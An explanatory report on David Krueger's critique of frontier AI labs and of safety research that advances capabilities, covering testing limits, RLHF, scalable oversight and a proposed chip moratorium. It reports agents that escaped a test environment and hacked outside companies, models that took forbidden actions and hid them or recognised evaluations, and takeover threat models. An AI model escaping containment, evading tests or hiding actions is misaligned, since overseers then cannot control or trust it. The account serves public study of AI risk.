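# David Krueger's criticism of frontier AI companies and of safety research that advances capabilities

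## Who David Krueger is and what the dispute is about

David Krueger is an American machine learning researcher, a professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, the Quebec institute for artificial intelligence. He initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, in which many leading figures in AI called for reducing the risk of human extinction from the technology. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligent AI. According to his Mila profile, *David Scott Krueger*, he works to reduce the risk of extinction through technical research as well as outreach, governance and advocacy. He criticizes the companies that build the most capable AI systems and much of the research that is supposed to make those systems safe.

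A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at essentially every task. Krueger told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that such a system could do anything a person can, including physical work through robotics, and do it better, cheaper and faster. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or easier to turn into useful products.

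Alignment means getting an AI system to want what its designers or users want, though people often use the word for any work that makes a model behave as intended. AI existential safety is the goal of preventing AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, by technical or political means. In February 2023 Krueger posted a note on terminology to make the point that alignment and existential safety differ. A perfectly aligned system could serve an owner who wants something ruinous, and a treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence would make people safer without aligning any system.

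### From an online course to the Statement on AI Risk

In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a comment piece in New Scientist, Krueger recalled that until 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. Late that year he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks, which included a network that wrote rambling text one character at a time. Hinton's team in Toronto had just won the leading image-recognition contest with deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find their own representations of data. Krueger's estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from a century or more to a couple of decades. In 2013 he began a master's degree in Montreal, in Yoshua Bengio's group, and he believes he was the second person to enter the field largely out of worry about extinction.

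Krueger hoped that the experts had good reasons not to worry. He told the Canadian committee that he found hardly anyone had thought about it, and that for most of his time in the field researchers treated the subject as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it.

The text of one early quarrel survives. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI might surpass people and then wipe them out, and the press took up a simplified version. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play the danger down. He then shared the appearance on the group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He thought the institute's list of research priorities showed how little anyone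 understood, so the field needed to radically refocus its research on the risks, not simply do more of it. He added that "an even bigger priority is political change".

His reason was that nations, companies and individuals compete and think in the short term, so for many of them the immediate benefit of a more powerful AI tool will outweigh a possible long-term danger. He had no remedy for this competition, which seemed to him a natural phenomenon, and suggested, with a smiley, that people might start with world peace. The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

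Krueger wrote that email years before Anthropic existed, so it is better evidence of his earlier views than anything he says now. He also showed some restraint in it, granting in a footnote that nobody had proved that an AI would seek power by default.

Krueger writes in the second part of his memoir, *Diary of a doomer*, that Bengio soon went from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2016 polite indifference had mostly replaced open mockery. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and go back to talking about computer vision. He spent 2018 as an intern on DeepMind's safety team and took a post at Cambridge in 2021.

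Because of large language models, getting a model to do what it was capable of had by then become a practical problem, and alignment had become a popular research topic. According to the third part of *Diary of a doomer*, senior researchers also began to come to Krueger in 2021 and 2022 with real fear about extinction and ask what to do. This account relies on his memory of private conversations, but the signatures he gathered soon afterwards fit it well.

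The Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the danger seriously.

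Some commentators suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or rules that would favour their own firms. Krueger rejects the broader claim that talk of extinction is a corporate scam, because people were working on AI safety before these companies existed. The companies therefore did not invent the idea, though this does not explain why any particular executive signed. Whatever their motives, the heads of the three main frontier companies have endorsed Krueger's premise, so the remaining dispute is about what a person who accepts it should do.

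Krueger had hoped governments would react more strongly. He joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the first government body set up to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Henri Mattila recounts in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger left in early 2024, after about six months, because he could not keep speaking publicly and thought the institute's technical work was inadequate. He moved to Montreal the same year. He has continued to do technical research. Posts listed under his name include a "sober look" in November 2024 at steering vectors, a technique for changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, and work from July 2025 on reading that activity to detect high-stakes conversations.

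### Evitable

Krueger launched the nonprofit in November 2025 with a post titled *AI is not inevitable*. The nonprofit's name is the opposite of "inevitable", and its mission is to inform and organise the public and to "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence". He wrote that the obstacles "are political, not technical". In an early 2026 comment, he said the hope behind the nonprofit was that in ten years people will look back on the race much as they now look back on slavery.

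Evitable's funding proposal calls for an indefinite pause, secured by an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In interviews in April and June 2026, Krueger explained to Mattila why he would target hardware. If governments allowed powerful AI but required humans to make the important decisions, enforcing the rule would mean monitoring what everyone does on every computer, because AI is software and Krueger expects an openly available version of any dangerous system within roughly a year. He thinks such monitoring would concentrate power dangerously and probably fail anyway. If governments instead let people use AI as they like, everyone has to hope that the systems are aligned well enough and that competing interests happen to balance. Krueger thinks that removing the giant data centres, the recent chips and the means of making them would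 avoid both outcomes, and that this is feasible because the supply chain runs through so few places. Ordinary consumer devices would stay, and the time gained would go to the unsolved technical and social questions.

Mattila, who doubts both the doomsday scenarios and the case for sweeping intervention, objects that controls on this scale would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise, and argues that whoever proposes them bears the burden of proof. The hardware plan addresses part of this objection because it leaves private computers alone, but a government that can shut down an industry still has great power, however narrow its target. Krueger also leaves the leaders of the major powers to work out how each could be sure the others were not secretly building superintelligence.

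The organisation has also listed ways its own work could do harm, chiefly by polarising opinion about AI along party lines or damaging the reputation of people associated with it. It promises fact-checking, message testing and political balance in its hiring. Its worry about polarisation is in some tension with its 2026 plan to turn the US midterm elections into a yes-or-no referendum on continued frontier AI development.

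### A danger more social than technical

Krueger bases his opinion of what AI safety research can achieve on where he thinks the danger comes from. Many people who worry about extinction expect that an AI system will ruthlessly pursue something other than human well-being unless its designers get the engineering right. Krueger finds that plausible, but he told Mattila that the source of many of these problems is "more likely to be social than technical". His reason is that people may build ruthless systems on purpose, for instance to make a profit, if such systems win, which better engineering would not prevent.

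Krueger takes the technical problems seriously. More than a decade of research, including his own, has not solved how to align AI, test whether it is safe or understand how it reaches its decisions. He thinks these problems could take decades more or prove effectively unsolvable for current kinds of systems. But he has consistently doubted that technical research will decide the outcome, and founding Evitable changed his work far more than his beliefs. During his Cambridge years he wrote, in a profile on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, that AI posed an unprecedented problem of global coordination in which technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" part. He had said much the same in the mailing-list email.

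Krueger's fullest statement of the social danger is the idea of gradual disempowerment, which he developed with Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In a post of early 2026, *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, he argues that companies and governments do not intrinsically care about people. They pursue profit, growth or national security, and they serve human interests tolerably well because for now they need people to do the work and make the decisions. Once AI does both better, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't, and the owners who grow richest will be those who have stopped making decisions. Institutions could then keep pursuing their goals while using up what people need to live, even if no AI system ever rebelled. To the objection that customers and firms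 will prefer AI they can trust, Krueger answers that this would hold if trustworthiness required no trade-offs, and that even then it would leave harms to third parties. He compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars at each press but each time has a one per cent chance of destroying the world. He thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition drives both gradual disempowerment and a sudden AI takeover, with companies ignoring the warning signs until a system escapes control.

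### How likely, and how soon

Krueger's estimates of the time left have become shorter and his warnings starker. In his testimony to the Canadian committee, he put superintelligence "about five years away" if nobody acts. In the 2026 interviews with Mattila, he expected superhuman AI "probably within four years" and superhuman robotics within another four, and called the end of humanity "more likely than not" on the current trajectory. He added that things still had a good chance of turning out all right, or even very well, without a change of course. A 2026 episode of the podcast For Humanity presented his view that less than five years remain to change direction. In September 2026, Vennavally-Rao's *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* reported his view that an industry plan to slow down would not be enough, and that extinction is only a question of when if the slowdown does not go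 far enough.

Krueger gave Mattila no calculation to support these judgements. When asked how a catastrophe would come about, he first said that nobody knows, then described a world in which AI runs industry, weapons and government, and robots mine, design and build more robots with no human involvement. Mattila was not fully persuaded, and said that people are very good at resisting technology, even when it would help them, as the world's poorest regions show. Krueger replied that those who decline to use AI become weaker and an easy target for those who use it. His argument holds if AI gives a large advantage and stronger parties use that advantage against weaker ones. Mattila noted that many countries already face an overwhelming disadvantage and keep their sovereignty, but Krueger thinks they have less sovereignty than it appears.

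His case for stopping, however, does not depend on the risk being above one half. *AI is not inevitable* treats uncertainty as decisive, because no one can be confident that progress will stall in time and it is unreasonable to stake everyone's life on it. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, holds that every other effort to make society resilient is meaningless if humanity dies out. A reader who put the risk at five per cent could accept this reasoning, but would have more reason than Krueger does to ask what a halt would sacrifice and whether a less drastic measure would remove most of the danger.

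### The three disputes

Krueger's first criticism is that frontier AI companies are racing towards superintelligence even though they cannot provide assurance, meaning a well-justified demonstration that a system is safe and doesn't just seem safe. The companies' defenders point to their testing and published safety policies, and the two sides disagree about how much these can establish.

He also argues that much of what is called alignment or safety research mainly makes AI more useful, and that it reassures the public while the danger grows. A single method can make a model both safer and easier to sell, so people who agree on every fact about it may still disagree on whether to call it safety work.

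The last dispute is over what people who fear extinction should do with their careers. Krueger holds that technical work inside existing institutions cannot substitute for stopping the race. The main opposing view is that if someone is going to build these systems anyway, the outcome will be better with people who take the danger seriously working at the leading companies. This view depends heavily on the assumption that the systems will be built anyway. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the usual argument for inevitability, that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, is false. Someone who shares all his fears but thinks a halt is politically unachievable could still take a job at one of these companies.

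## The charge that companies race ahead without showing their systems are safe

In testimony to a Canadian House of Commons committee, Krueger said that AI companies are explicitly trying to build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to control it, and that "the plan is basically to roll the dice." Engineers grow a deep-learning system by training it rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they do not understand how the existing systems work. Companies can therefore instil the goals they want only approximately, and Krueger thinks a small error might lead a superintelligence to take the resources people need to survive. Nobody can confirm beforehand that a system is safe, because the available tests can only show that it is dangerous.

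The point about tests is partly logical. A single bad result proves that a system misbehaves in some circumstances, but good results, however many, cover only the circumstances the testers thought of. Nobody can safely test the most important case, in which a very capable system has a real chance to seize power. Krueger also told the committee that no amount of investment should be expected to solve control or testing in the foreseeable future. The only support he gave for this forecast was the past decade's lack of success.

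Krueger puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *…but have the weights left the server?*, a summer 2026 post, he points out that other safety-critical industries demand failure rates of around one in a million, along with a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the product meets the standard. AI companies "can't do that in full generality", so in his view they should not build these systems at all. Regulators can hold aircraft makers to such a figure because engineers can test parts to destruction and count failures over millions of flights. Superintelligence has no such record, so the standard amounts to a ban until the science changes, a result Krueger accepts. Someone who thought the danger was remote or the benefits enormous could agree with him about the limits of testing and still ask for less proof.

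Most of his specific examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI. He has said little about Google DeepMind in particular, so his case against it is his general criticism of frontier companies.

### Seeming aligned and being aligned

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger argues that giving a system the right goals is one problem and finding out whether it has them is another, potentially much harder one, which he calls the assurance problem. It arises because developers do not program a model's goals. They reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as a trainer rewards a dog for tricks, and they see only the outputs, not the goals behind them. Krueger writes that when a company calls a model aligned, it means the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. The loose use of the word "alignment" makes the claim sound stronger than that. He says developers are unwilling to give a strong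 justification for it, and he believes they are also unable to.

Current models also misbehave some of the time, and nobody knows how aligned a model needs to be. Krueger expects the problem to get worse, because a smarter system may be able to deceive its testers and because companies plan to reach superintelligence by having each generation of AI build a better one. The final system could work so differently from today's that people could learn little about it using methods developed now.

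Krueger also had a low opinion of the UK AI Safety Institute's work because he worried about false assurance. That opinion and the limits on his public outreach led him to leave. He told Mattila that safety testing is immature and will predictably break down, and he has called many of the methods "silly" and "BS". If he is right, a government tester could do harm that a company's own tester could not, because the public has more reason to trust an official result. But he acknowledged in his testimony that tests can reveal danger, which a government would want to know about. The harm he describes comes from treating a clean result as proof that a system is safe, and an institute could avoid this by stating plainly what its tests do not rule out.

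### The "vibes" remark

Krueger gave Mattila an example of testing that had already begun to fail. He said that Anthropic had more or less admitted in its most recent release that "We kind of just went on based on vibes in the end", because it could not evaluate its models properly. He did not name the model, but he probably meant Claude Mythos Preview. The interviews took place in April and June 2026, and Anthropic published that model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, in April.

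Anthropic says in the card that its judgements of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the most concrete tests that they no longer gave useful information. Anthropic fell back on trends in performance, which it calls highly noisy, and on reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

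Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, though it was less confident in its conclusion about the model's ability to speed up AI research than it had been for any earlier model. Krueger's paraphrase also leaves out that Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. Before using the model widely inside the company, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first. Krueger may instead have meant Mythos 5, released in June. In that model's card, Anthropic judged that it stayed below the threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Krueger exaggerated what the company said, but the trend he described is real and Anthropic reports it openly.

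He also said that Anthropic was fairly sure the models recognised the tests. There is good evidence for this in the internal activity of Mythos Preview, where Anthropic's researchers found signs in about 29 per cent of test sessions that the model had recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better because of it, but evaluators lose the usual reason for assuming that its behaviour will carry over to real use. An OpenAI researcher goes further, arguing in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not.

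By September 2026 Krueger was blunter, saying in an interview with Vennavally-Rao (2026), *‘State of emergency’*, that "the tests basically don't work" because an AI system can "play nice" or "play dumb". This goes further than his testimony, and it is too strong, because Anthropic's testers did catch Mythos Preview and other models taking forbidden actions in rare cases, and apparently hiding them in even rarer ones.

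According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, Anthropic argued in an April risk update that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview, roughly meaning that the model steadily pursued goals of its own. Redwood adds that such assessments are not yet critical, because a model at this level seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That is a reasonable defence of releasing a particular model in 2026, but it weakens as models become more capable and does not address Krueger's claim about superintelligence.

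Some of the companies' senior researchers come close to agreeing with him about superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Neither concludes that development must stop now.

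### The escaped agents

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Some observers praised OpenAI for its frankness. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," Krueger responded in Common Dreams.

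He then demanded that OpenAI show that the system had not copied itself onto someone else's computer. To copy itself, the system would have needed its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Krueger admitted that this did not seem all that likely, and that he had been slow to ask because he did not want to look alarmist or ignorant. He thinks the public should make the same demand after every escape, because otherwise people assume an incident is over before anyone has shown that it is.

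Commenters replied that a copy of the weights was very unlikely. Companies probably keep the weights on different machines from the ones that run an agent's code, guard them much more closely and limit how much data can leave. Reaching them through OpenAI's own network would also have set off many more alarms than breaking out of a test environment. Others had already asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records, which would contain evidence of any attempt, and the company had promised a technical report.

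In his replies, Krueger said that the likelihood was beside the point and that "The onus should be on them" to build the case. He questioned whether the logs were sufficient, whether anyone or anything could have tampered with them, and whether OpenAI could trust an investigation that relied heavily on AI. He conceded that he did not know computer security well, but cited a conference talk suggesting that the model had gained full control of the machine it was running on. Another commenter suggested that the software that runs the agent could leave without the weights and use stolen credentials to keep using the model on OpenAI's servers, which a search for copied weights would miss.

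The commenters are probably right that no copy escaped. Whether the logs can settle this depends on who sees them and which period they cover, and the record on this supports Krueger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed its own incidents, both said that staff did not notice at first when AI tried to break out. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face breach, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company set the terms, gave them a few days on site and limited the review to events within roughly one week. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week and seems more relevant to the safety of the weights than the attack on Hugging Face. In September the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped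 containment.

OpenAI could meet this demand far more easily than the demand for a general safety case, because this one concerns a single past event and independent experts could judge the evidence without first solving alignment.

### Why no company stops alone

The companies' main defence is that a company that stops alone gives the lead to less careful rivals. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, Pacing the Frontier, which asks the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of development. As Axios reports, they wrote that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says the same pressure gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls that their competitors don't use.

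Many people extend the argument from companies to countries. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of benefits such as cures for most major diseases or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. His alternative is a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes its competitors compete on safety too.

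Competition can lead two companies, A and B, to race even though both would do better if both paused. In this made-up example, whose numbers are not Krueger's, a company gets 4 if it races while the other pauses, 3 if both pause, 2 if both race and 1 if it pauses while the other races. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

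A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. An enforceable agreement to pause solves this prisoner's dilemma, but a promise does not, because each company gains by breaking it.

Now suppose that a race between the two ends in disaster, so each company gets 0 if both race. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 0 by racing, so pausing is now better. Racing is still better if B pauses, so each company has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to race.

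The table would change again if, as Krueger believes, superintelligence is ruinous whoever builds it. Racing alone and pausing alone would then also be worth 0, and neither company could gain by racing. Competition is therefore an excuse for racing only if a company believes that its own victory would be reasonably safe and clearly safer than a rival's.

Anthropic's supporters believe that AI is more likely to go well if Anthropic leads than if another company does. One of them, RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), supposes that the chance of things going right is about 80 per cent if Anthropic moves quickly and 60 per cent if another company does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The reasoning is sound if the gap is real and Anthropic's presence does not make everyone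 else go faster. But a company that cannot show how safe its own system is will also struggle to show how much safer it is than a competitor's.

The prisoner's dilemma also implies that companies should welcome binding rules, which would free them from it. Their conduct has been mixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI says he has talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

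### A slower race or a moratorium

In the September essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other reason was the OpenAI escape. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

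The essay proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. None of this means "halting model training or technical progress". Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

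Krueger told Vennavally-Rao that calls to slow down were "very, very welcome" but that these plans were "not going far enough, fast enough". He wants "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". He and the plans' supporters disagree because they have different expectations of how long alignment research will take. An extra year or two would be valuable if alignment is nearly solved, but would help little if it needs decades. Krueger's distrust of tests is only a partial objection to the outside evaluators, because they would also examine how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its commitments.

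In November Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed it by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

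Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the pause in pretraining to change little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the group's forecasting model somewhat underestimates the delay. Other research at the company continues during the pause. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty,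 but even 37 days is far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the usual reason against pausing: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

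Krueger replies with his plan to eliminate advanced chips and the means of making them. He told the Canadian committee that there may be better and less costly ways to enforce a halt, but that the plan is well worth its cost if necessary. The plan answers the claim that a halt is physically impossible. It does not show that Washington and Beijing would agree to one, and Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) answers the China argument differently, arguing that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. Moving first would then set the United States back less than Bessent assumes, though it would not stop China's own research.

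The interviewer Mattila objected to the moratorium on different grounds. He accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons, but he thinks restricting AI, which is code and information, would go against the spirit of the First Amendment and let the best-connected firms gather power. Krueger also fears an overbearing state, which is partly why he wants to target hardware rather than monitor how people use AI. He calls the monitoring approach "lock it down" and told Mattila that past attempts at this kind of authoritarianism have all been imperfect.

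The plan Amodei proposed in November would also give governments new powers to block the training or release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk. Officials would have to judge each model using the same uncertain tests, whereas a ban on advanced chips would leave them less discretion and do far more damage to the industry.

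## The charge that alignment research mainly improves products

Krueger's second criticism is of alignment research, which is meant to make AI safe. The best-known result of that research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. RLHF also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

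### How GPT-3 became a product

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

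P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters may mark an answer down because it is dangerous or because it is useless, and the single score does not distinguish between these faults.

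In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger describes how alignment techniques made GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, easier to use. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user had to list other fruits with their French names, put "apple" at the end and let the model continue the pattern. A clever enough user could get it to do basically everything ChatGPT later did. Alignment techniques taught it to act as though it wanted to follow instructions, so users no longer needed such workarounds.

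OpenAI had measured something like this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In those raters' judgment, alignment training improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

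By Krueger's definition this was real alignment work, because it changed what the model tried to do rather than what it could do. He doubts that it made anyone safer. In the February 2023 note on terminology, he wrote that the main effect of making systems moderately better aligned might be that people want much more AI, though he did not estimate how much more. He thought the case for alignment as a route to safety was much weaker for small improvements than for a complete solution.

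### A line of research he helped to set out

Krueger is criticising a programme he helped to write. During his internship at DeepMind, he was second author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), a research agenda that proposed to align AI agents in much the way RLHF does. A reward model would learn from the user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent would separately learn how to achieve it by pursuing the reward. The plan assumed that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

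The agenda required that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than other agents, because otherwise people would have a reason to build unaligned ones. It also listed as an advantage that researchers could plug in more capable agents as these became available. The intended tasks ranged from answering emails to running a business.

Usefulness was therefore part of the safety argument from the start. A company under competitive pressure won't adopt a safety method that makes its product worse, and Krueger firmly believes that companies face this pressure. So an alignment method isn't objectionable just because it also helps sales. But this argument only supports making aligned systems as attractive as the unaligned ones they would replace. According to Krueger, the unaligned version of GPT-3 was hardly a product, and alignment created most of the demand.

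Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions and discussed the possible harms of each. They included directions that might do harm, because excluding them would have left "a very empty document". They warned that a system able to infer what people believe could absorb human knowledge at scale, which would remove one of the main barriers to a dangerously powerful AI. They worried that preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, could let someone use precise knowledge of people's preferences to win their trust and exploit it. They also warned that methods that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

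A model trained with RLHF may learn to mislead its raters as it learns to please them, and a more capable model may do so better. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a post about a 2023 survey of the method's flaws, says RLHF offers "new capabilities" but faces "many old problems". It recommends that companies disclose more about how they deal with the risks, so that outsiders can hold them to account.

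### Scalable oversight

RLHF needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Jan Leike, lead author of the 2018 agenda, said in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that he usually thinks of scalable oversight as training AIs to help people supervise. The 2018 agenda already included a version of this idea, in which each trained agent helps the user evaluate the next one.

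On 25 January 2023 Krueger posted *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. People often justified this research with the example of an AI chief executive, whose decisions would be too complex for a human to check. Krueger thought nobody should aim to build one. He argued that researchers should instead get AI to robustly do simpler things that people feel able to judge by themselves or with conventional tools, and that there should be broad agreement against anything more ambitious. He wrote that, from this point of view, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research".

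The judgement depends on the goal. Someone who expects companies to build AI chief executives regardless of objections has a good reason to want ways of supervising those systems. Krueger himself allowed for one use of the research, as a second check. A developer could refuse to deploy a system unless people working without AI help and people working with it both concluded that the system was safe.

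One commenter argued that Krueger's alternative would also advance capabilities, since Krueger had written that even the simpler work would probably require models that learn more from fewer examples. Another objected that a system clever enough to be a chief executive is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it the job, so it would be better to ask companies to stop building larger models. Krueger, apparently, replied that this was reasonable but that he saw no conflict between the two requests. His later campaign against advanced chips is closer to the second commenter's position, because it would limit how powerful a system anyone can build, whatever they train it to do.

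In a later edit to the post, Krueger said his main worry was that the argument for scalable oversight is somewhat circular, rather than that the research advances capabilities. People are supposed to trust a new system because a safe assistant helped them check it, and to trust that assistant because an earlier one helped them check it. This works only if they start with an assistant they know is safe, and Krueger doesn't think anyone has built one. The objection would apply even if the research didn't advance capabilities.

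### What "alignment" has come to mean

Krueger's 2026 posts on terminology discuss the use of reassuring terms. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls a researcher telling him that they worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Around 2015, people worried about extinction took up the term "AI safety" to make their concern respectable, and stretched it to cover problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Others then used "alignment" for the specific problem of a superintelligence that turns on people. The meaning of that word also broadened after GPT-3.

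Krueger distinguishes a system that behaves as intended from one that acts on its owner's values. A translation app only needs to behave as intended, but an agent that acts on its own initiative may need to act on its owner's values. If the agent's values are slightly wrong, its owner may be unable to take back control. He says many researchers mean only that a model behaves as intended when they call it "pretty aligned". He expects companies to move towards agents that guess what a user would want next, even if nobody can show that they are trustworthy, because such agents are more powerful. Other people still talk as though solving alignment were the same as preventing catastrophe, a confusion he wrote about in 2023.

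He concludes that all these confusions make the situation seem better than it is. That is mostly right, though one of them can also make it seem worse. If alignment means doing what people want, a model that fails only because it lacks the ability counts as misaligned. Under the same definition, any gain in ability also counts as progress on alignment.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often that happens. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary ability tests into one capabilities score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on a safety test matched their ranking on that score. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings, and they called anything under 40 per cent low.

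| Alignment test | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

MT-Bench has an AI model grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, and Chatbot Arena has people vote between two anonymous models. The ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the two alignment tests behaved much like additional ability tests. A company could improve its alignment results just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for passing off work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other qualities.

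The study supports Krueger's complaint about the word, but it doesn't show that alignment research speeds up AI. Both tests measure what people like in an answer, and neither would reveal a model that was waiting for a chance to escape. Ren and colleagues also cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable, so researchers can sometimes separate robustness from capability.

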